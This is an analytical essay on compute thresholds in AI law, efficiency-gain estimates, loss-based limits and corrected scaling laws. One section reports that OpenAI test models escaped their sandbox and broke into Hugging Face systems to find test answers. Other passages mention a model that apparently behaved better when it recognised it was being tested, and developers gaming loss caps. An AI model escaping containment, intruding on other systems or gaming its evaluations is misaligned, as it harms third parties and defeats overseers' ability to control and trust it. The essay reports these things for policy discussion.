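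If Nesov is right that some Opus 4 models were below 10^26, his original estimate for them was at least three times too high. Epoch allows for about that much error in its most confident estimates, but it was enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The 2025 exchange with Mollick was about the same threshold, and Anthropic's correction there was also downward. Two cases from one company are a small sample, but they fit the upward bias one would expect from benchmark-based estimates of an unusually efficient developer, and they suggest that existing counts include too many Claude models above 10^26. They don't show whether estimates for OpenAI or Google have the same bias.

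Nesov thinks the disclosure is compatible with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 operations to train its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If it did, the company would have trained some frontier models under California's definition, but many of the models it sells would not qualify.

Readers of the thread were more worried about international agreements. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, under which the world could safely publish advances in training methods because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor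 of three, somebody copying it would still need 10^26. That is a fair answer for now, although the 3 × 10^26 and the factor of three are both guesses, and another threefold improvement would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

### Anthropic's proposal and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. It now proposes a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research, as well as the size of a single training run.

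According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. In late July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the connection between their test environment and the internet, and got out. They inferred that the answers to the test might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and then broke into parts of its production systems.

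The incident did fall outside SB 53, but the public evidence points to reasons other than compute. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which need not mean a compute threshold. Among the incidents developers must report, SB 53 includes losing control of a frontier model only if this causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injured nobody would not qualify on that ground, however much compute the models had used.

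OpenAI has requested changes that address a different gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to bypass another organisation's security. The two models were in internal testing when they escaped.

McCandlish could still be right that the models were also below 10^26, because OpenAI has not published their compute. Even so, a threshold of 10^25 would probably not have made the hack reportable without other changes to the law. California is considering some such changes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, announces recommendations for broader incident reporting, minimum standards for all AI companies,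 and independent testing during and after training. The Hugging Face case supports changes of this kind much better than it supports moving the compute threshold.

### What a single total leaves out

Even if every developer published an exact compute figure, the totals would be hard to compare, because each one combines kinds of computing that do very different things and leaves out others.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* discusses o1-high, a version of an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The reinforcement learning that taught o1 to reason probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch argues that, at this scale, an operation spent on reasoning training improved the model far more than one spent on pretraining. If a law counts both kinds of operation equally,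 a modest increase in total compute can hide a large increase in ability.

Epoch also reports that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Tenfold growth every five months is about 250-fold a year, and tenfold every three months is 10,000-fold. Growth this fast can't last long. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one tenfold step makes the two about equal, and each step after that requires several times as much total compute. The rapid growth shows that reasoning training could soon become a large part of total compute, but not that the total will grow at the same rate.

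A model's training compute can depend on whether the total includes generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. If a model with 500 billion parameters wrote a third of that text, generating those 5 trillion tokens took another 5 × 10^24 operations, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Counting them brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold even though the training run itself is the same.

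The accounting gets harder if the developer generated 15 trillion tokens and kept the best 5 trillion. The total is 2.4 × 10^25 if all the generated text counts, and 1.4 × 10^25 if only the kept text does. EU law includes data generation, whereas Carnegie's description of SB 53 mentions only pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to EU and California regulators.

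In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model gains abilities that took a great deal of computing to produce, but most of that computing is counted in the larger model's total. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the much larger Mythos 5. This is a guess, but it affects how to read the disclosure. A model can use under 10^26 operations in training and still depend on a run that used more. In that case, its low total does not mean that a developer without the larger model could build it with the same amount of computing.

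A related EU rule covers companies that further train another company's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on the duties of a provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This cutoff is as much a convention as the 10^25 threshold. It is clear, but a short run of reinforcement learning could change a model considerably while using far less compute than the cutoff.

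Nesov reads the published loss curves as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining a model after releasing it, then release it again under a new version number. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train the first version and adds 1.5 × 10^25 for each later one, the second version is below the American threshold and the third is above it, though the third may be only slightly better than the second.

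Finally, Hooker raises the extra computing done when a model is used. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, without changing the training total. The thresholds are about training, so leaving out this computing is not an accounting error.

### Whether the EU should raise its threshold

Experts and EU governments have asked for the threshold to be updated, and the forecasts are the main argument for raising it. If between 103 and 306 models exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, the threshold will no longer single out the most advanced ones, and many developers will have duties that the law meant for a few. Epoch concludes that regulators who use a fixed compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

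A threshold that moves with the frontier would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would add only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But such a rule could exclude many of Anthropic's models. Suppose the largest run was just over 10^26 operations in February 2025, when Grok-3 came out, and grew 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario. By February 2027 it would be about 2 × 10^27, and the threshold would be a tenth of that, 2 × 10^26. Most Claude models released in 2026 would be below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

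Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would have much the same effect, unless the Commission used its power to designate models individually. This is the strongest reason to keep 10^25 for now. The case for raising it assumes that the most capable models are trained with the most compute, which was often untrue at one leading developer in 2026. Oddly, Europe is under pressure to revise 10^25 just as Anthropic recommends the same number to American legislators.

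The concern about the number of models is still reasonable, since a regulator with 300 models on its list may examine none of them properly. But most of that growth comes from developers reaching 10^25 after the leaders have moved past it, and a higher compute threshold is a blunt way to exclude them. Anthropic's proposal would apply the 10^25 threshold only to large developers. California already has a test of this kind, a $500 million revenue threshold. Such a test would exempt a small company that reaches 10^25 in 2028 without also exempting a large company that trains efficiently. It would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model, so the Commission would still need the power to designate such a model itself.

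## Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient

A fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Estimates of this efficiency gain range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things, and partly because a few unusual models can change the result greatly.

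### How analysts infer the rate

The simplest method is to find two models with similar scores and compare their training compute. Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B, from September 2023. It also scores higher, at 116.6 against 111.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one number. This comparison suggests that efficiency improves about 15-fold a year. But Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scores 113.6 and took only about 17% more compute than Llama 3 8B. Comparing the two Llamas suggests an improvement of only about 1.2-fold a year. Both estimates are a little low because Llama 3 8B has the highest score of the three, but the scores are imprecise. Epoch's range for Llama 3 8B is about 102 to 120.

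To avoid depending on one pair, analysts fit a formula to many models:

score = k × log10(compute) + b

Here k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b represents the quality of the training methods. Suppose k is 10, and a new model scores 5 points more than an old one trained with the same compute. Gaining those 5 points through compute alone would have taken about 3.2 (10^0.5) times as much compute, so the new methods are 3.2 times as efficient. If k is 5 instead, the same gain would have taken 10 times as much compute. Halving k squares the estimated efficiency gain, so the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in k.

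### From threefold to sixtyfold

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the threefold figure, estimates how fast the compute needed to predict standard test texts with a given error has fallen. It uses more than 200 results from models dated 2012 to 2023. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before reasoning models appeared.

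*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead holds the Epoch index score fixed and estimates about a sixfold improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama, and then applied it to other developers' models. They attribute much of their uncertainty to k. They also excluded models they knew were distilled from larger ones, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained.

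The sixtyfold figure comes from a reanalysis posted on an internet forum in late 2025, with a warning that it might contain major mistakes. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and holds constant the score on a different index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, the author picked the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes was 57-fold a year, which the author rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold.

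A single score level accounts for much of the difference between the weighted average of 57-fold a year and the median of 16-fold. At a score of 45, the fitted line implies that the compute needed was falling 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold. A critic on the forum suspected that the difference came from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, which had used a lot of compute for their capabilities. The author reran the analysis without those two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median, and the critic withdrew the claim.

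Even the author did not believe the figure of 60, and gave an overall estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. The critic's forecast for the year to September 2026 implied about 13-fold. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and found a median of about tenfold, but considered it unreliable because the results ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

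Most of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The forum estimate is a catch-up rate, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of stronger models and copy published methods. Their models may also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use, and may have been trained with the benchmarks in mind. All of this makes catching up look faster than progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability spreading to smaller companies needs the catch-up rate, while the frontier rate matters more for predicting when anyone will first reach a new ability.

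### Gains that depend on scale

All three estimates give one rate for models of every size, which is probably wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from the earlier estimate that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models, and these explained less than a factor of ten. Innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold gain.

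They then trained models of increasing size with two designs, the transformer that modern language models use and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating this trend to the largest models raised the efficiency gain they could explain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer. So the historical rate depends heavily on a one-time switch that the industry has already made.

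It also follows that thresholds weaken at different speeds. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, a threshold of 10^26 operations weakens faster than one of 10^23.

Davidson wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself by inventing better algorithms while the supply of chips stays about the same. In another invented example, a company's new model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. At last year's scale of 10^25, the new methods match what the old ones did with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction for this difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure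 their progress every few months. That is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

### How quickly 10^26 ages

The three headline rates have very different consequences for a threshold of 10^26 operations. The last column assumes Nvidia H100 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Improvement per year | After three years, 10^26 operations do what once took | Compute then needed to match an old 10^26 model | Time to train it |
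|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,000 chips for 107 days |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1,000 chips for 13 days |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^31 | 4.6 × 10^20 | One chip for 13 days |

The last row is not believable. A run of 4.6 × 10^20 operations could train a model with 300 million parameters on about 250 billion tokens, and there is no sign that a model that small could match one trained with 10^26 operations. A sixtyfold yearly gain may describe a few months of rapid catching up, but it is not a sound basis for a three-year projection. The first row is probably too optimistic for a regulator, since it assumes that methods improve no faster than they did before 2023. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The index measures scores rather than efficiency, and greater spending could explain part of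 the change, but the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

Even if training efficiency only triples each year, a developer who stays just below 10^26 gains the equivalent of 27 times as much compute in three years. The case for reviewing the threshold regularly therefore doesn't depend on which estimate is right, although how often to review it does. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26. According to 机器之心, he also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above that level.

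Falling prices are a poor guide to how fast training becomes more efficient. In a separate paper on the cost of using AI, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, the fall was about threefold a year. A model can even take less compute to train but cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. It cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

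### Pretraining loss instead of compute

A limit on what a model can do, unlike a limit on training compute, would not weaken as training becomes more efficient. This makes pretraining loss an attractive quantity to limit. A developer who finds a method twice as efficient can reach a given loss with half the compute, but the limit on loss still applies.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He proposes perplexity, which is loss in another form, as a measure that companies could share. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and its log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he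 does not know what they will be. He also expects current safety checks to work less well by then. He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about 17 months at the old rate. The recent rate comes from less than a year of data, so neither estimate is a firm prediction, but an agreement that took a year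 to negotiate could easily come too late.

The acceleration could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, but that change came in 2024, so it can't explain an acceleration in 2026.

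### What loss misses

Kaplan first objects that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and his best evidence is OpenAI's models. The table gives their loss, their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and the scores Epoch AI published.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
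| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and computed its own index, but Epoch's scores rank the four models in the same order, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap. Loss did not track capability at Anthropic either, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

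A loss limit would therefore also become less effective over time, as developers improved everything that comes after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast this would happen. He used loss and release date to predict the Epoch scores of 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. On that evidence, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the uncapped rate. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which is some evidence against the worry about OpenAI's test data.

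Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading companies. The 52% estimate may also be too low, because no cap was in force when developers built these 19 models. Under a cap, they would move money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would probably speed up progress at a fixed loss.

### Why the companies' curves are not comparable

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of different companies' loss curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the gap does not mean that Anthropic's model is three times better at predicting text.

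Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 120. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their models' losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic look closer to the limit.

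This part is easy to fix by dividing the total error by the number of characters, which is the same however the text is split into tokens. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. The companies would also need a common test text that none of their models had seen in training. Ivanov used material published after all 19 models' training data ended. He could run the models himself, but an auditor of OpenAI or Anthropic would need access to the companies' private models as they were before later training.

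### How a developer could game a loss limit

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how training winds down, adding a second training objective, and testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The final product could be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Larsen and colleagues agree that developers could game a loss limit, but think it would be harder to game than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written an acceptable safety case. That seems right, since an inspector can at least recompute the loss.

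The third objection is that a cap could make models less safe by pushing companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence is a set of automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised that it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also accepts that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor and is one of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a cap.

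Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability index would catch a model like o3, but only after training. Regulators would therefore lose the main practical advantage of compute, which is that a developer knows the figure before training begins. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could measure loss on a common text and check for the tricks Kaplan describes.

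## Scaling laws and the errors found in them

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model trained with more compute will usually be better. The main evidence for this is scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. Other researchers have re-examined the two best-known laws and found mistakes in both.

### Fitting a scaling law

To fit a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss each one reaches. They then find a formula that reproduces those losses and use it to plan a model too expensive to train more than once.

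Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work, are the same two people who disclosed Anthropic's compute in 2026. They found that when a developer spends compute well, the loss follows a power law:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, whether the model is small or large. This pattern held over a roughly hundred-million-fold increase in compute.

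Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in a series of steps, the first of which is that loss falls reliably as compute grows. If it did not, a regulator could learn very little about a model before its training began by counting operations.

### Two laws that disagreed

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model trained on less text and a smaller one trained on more. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as compute^0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and put the exponent at about 0.5.

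The difference between these exponents has a large effect in practice. Under the 2020 law, a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a model 29 times bigger on about 3.5 times as much text. Under the 2022 law, the developer should increase both model size and text tenfold.

The 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model about a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better with the same compute. They trained that model, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. A successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit to old data,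 but they acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only comparable models at large scale.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 set-up and then changed one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from an exponent of 0.835. This is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their exponent for batch size, which lowered it from 0.88.

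| Set-up, with each change added in turn | Exponent | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 3 trillion parameters |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the settings for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 77 billion |

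Three of these changes explain most of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's final layer, which produces the next-token prediction, out of their compute count. This omission understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

They had also given every model the same warm-up, the opening period of training when adjustments start small and gradually grow. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the ideal length of the entire training run for some small models. The last cause was the optimiser settings, such as the batch size, which is how much text a model processes between adjustments. Every model used the same batch size, so the smallest models got only a few hundred adjustments.

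All three problems changed the exponent because they affected small models most. An error that shrinks as models grow changes the slope of the line, so the prediction gets worse the further anyone extends it, whereas an error of the same percentage for every model would only move the line up or down. At Chinchilla's compute, the reproduced 2020 set-up recommends a model about 40 times too large.

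Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the old law's error on learning-rate decay, the schedule for making smaller adjustments as training ends. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the decay moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and they reached 0.497 without any decay. So Hoffmann and colleagues were wrong about what caused the error, although their law was better than the old one.

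### The error in Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. Following models through training gave 0.50, and comparing models of different sizes at the same compute gave 0.49. Fitting a single formula to all the results gave 0.46:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

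The best split of a fixed compute budget is reached when shifting a little compute between text and model size no longer helps. At that point N^α is proportional to D^β. Since D is proportional to C/N, where C is compute, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). This exponent can be compared with the other two.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to replicate the formula. DeepMind had not published the losses as a table, so the team recovered them from a chart in a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates of every dot. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses and very little text per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

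| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| β/(α+β) | 0.457 (listed as 0.454) | 0.513 (0.02) |

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the cause. To fit the formula, a program called an optimiser searches for the values that give the smallest error across all the runs. The DeepMind team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the number being minimised hundreds of times smaller. The remaining improvements were then so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the best values.

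Rounding made the published formula fit even worse. The paper gives β as 0.28, but the replicators found a more precise value, 0.2849, in comments in its source file. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, rounding β inflates the third term by about 13%. Rounding accounts for most of the poor fit, but the unrounded values still fit significantly worse than the new ones.

The correction brought the formula into line with the other two methods. The old values implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the new values imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train it. Correcting the error that Besiroglu and colleagues found therefore strengthened the main recommendation of the paper they were criticising.

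At 10^26 operations, the best model under the old values has about 420 billion parameters and is trained on 39 trillion tokens. Under the new values, it has about 1 trillion parameters and is trained on 16 trillion tokens. If the new values are right, a developer who followed the old ones would reach a loss of 1.883 instead of 1.880 and waste about 23% of the compute, which is a lot of money for a company. The waste matters much less to a regulator who only counts total operations, and the European Commission accepts errors of 30% in that count anyway.

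The error is more serious for anyone who uses the formula to predict how much compute a future model will need. With the old values, the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 for a well-planned run of about 3 × 10^25 operations, but with the new values no amount of compute reaches that loss, because it equals E, the formula's lower limit on loss. In their summary of the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues list earlier work that relied on the faulty values, including a popular argument that developers were running out of training text and Epoch's own upper limit on the compute needed to train an AI that could replace human researchers.

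### An interval that needed 600,000 runs

In the original paper, Hoffmann and colleagues gave the formula's exponent as 0.46, with an 80% interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The unrounded estimate, 0.457, lies outside that interval, which was a clue that something was wrong.

The interval was also far too narrow for the number of models. Besiroglu and colleagues got a standard error of 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times the published width of 0.001. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making it 50 times narrower takes 50², or 2,500, times as many:

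240 × 2,500 = 600,000 runs

DeepMind had about 400. The square root of 600,000/400 is about 39, so the published interval was roughly 39 times too narrow.

The replication also contains a small error. It prints the multiplication as 240 × 2,116, which is about 508,000. The 2,116 is 46 squared, where 46 is the ratio of the widths before rounding up to 50. Using 46 instead of 50 does not change the conclusion.

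The faulty optimiser also made the interval too narrow. DeepMind had estimated the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the original runs, refitting the formula to each, and seeing how much the answer varies. The optimiser stopped early every time, so the answers stayed close to their starting point and looked very precise.

### Checks on the replication

A replication that reads its data off a chart also needs checking. Less than two weeks after the first version of the replication appeared, the Shape of Code blog post *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reported an error of about 10% in the replicators' model sizes. The blogger had extracted the same dots directly from the PDF and concluded that the replicators had misjudged the position of the axis labels.

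The claim depended on a dashed line that appeared to mark 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and the blogger then used a neighbouring chart to place it at 39.55 billion. In the replicators' own coordinates, the labels for 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million are evenly spaced, as they should be on a logarithmic axis, and this spacing also puts the line at 39.55 billion. So the evidence favours the replicators. The blogger had misread the line by about 1%, and this error grew to almost 10% at the far end of the axis.

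The criticism would have changed little even if it had been right. Refitting the formula with the blogger's sizes moved α from 0.35 to 0.33 and left β at 0.37. The implied exponent rose to about 0.53, within one standard error of the replicators' figure.

Sun and Xiao (2026) later checked the result with software that automatically extracts data from charts, described in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*. They recovered 115 runs from a different chart in the Chinchilla paper and got an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval 0.045 wide. Their data also come from DeepMind's experiments, so this confirms the reanalysis but is not a new test of the law.

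Chinchilla's model sizes are uncertain for another reason. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the size of each of the 50 models from its published design. None matched the published size, and the largest gap was 15.2%. Refitting the formula with the recalculated sizes still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

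They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same number left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48, because a fixed amount changes a small model's size proportionally more than a large one's. The mistakes in the 2020 study skewed its result in the same way.

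Most scaling laws would be harder to check than Chinchilla's. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 came with analysis code, and only 17 provided the models or their scores. In 23 cases, the papers did not describe how they had fitted their curves, the step that went wrong at DeepMind. Besiroglu and colleagues could reanalyse Chinchilla only because DeepMind had published its chart in a format that preserves the data.

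### Bias in the parabola method

Besides the formula, the Chinchilla method that gave 0.49 also had a problem. In this method, researchers choose a compute budget, train models of several sizes, each with that budget, and plot their losses against size. The points form a valley, because a model can be too small or too big for its budget. Researchers fit a parabola to the points, take its lowest point as the best size, and repeat this for other budgets. The method needs only simple curve fitting, and Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used it.

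Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. The true loss curve is not a parabola. Unless α and β are equal, one side is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola is not the lowest point of the curve. When they applied the method to noise-free losses generated from Chinchilla's published formula, using a wide range of model sizes, its estimate of the best amount of training text was about 5% too low at 10^24 operations.

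The exponent was correct in that test because the parabola's estimate was off by the same percentage at every budget. The exponent is wrong if researchers also centre their range of sizes badly, by an amount that changes as the budget grows. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the published charts for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

They also recovered the Llama 3 data from Meta's chart. Extended to the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the parabola method gave a figure for training text about 60% higher than the full formula did. If the formula is right, following the parabola would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million by their estimate (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). That estimate assumes the H100 chip's 8-bit speed, and at the 16-bit speed it would be about $2.8 million.

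Most of this waste probably comes from how Meta laid out its experiments. In a simulation with Llama 3's nearly equal exponents and a badly centred range of sizes, the method wasted only 0.2% of the compute. Once Czech and colleagues removed the off-centre and nearly flat valleys from Meta's data, the two methods gave almost the same result.

### How far a fitted curve can be extended

Correcting all these errors would leave a harder problem unsolved, because very different formulas can fit the same runs equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Starting from the result of the standard fitting procedure, they searched for the most extreme formulas that fitted at least as well. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed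 to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

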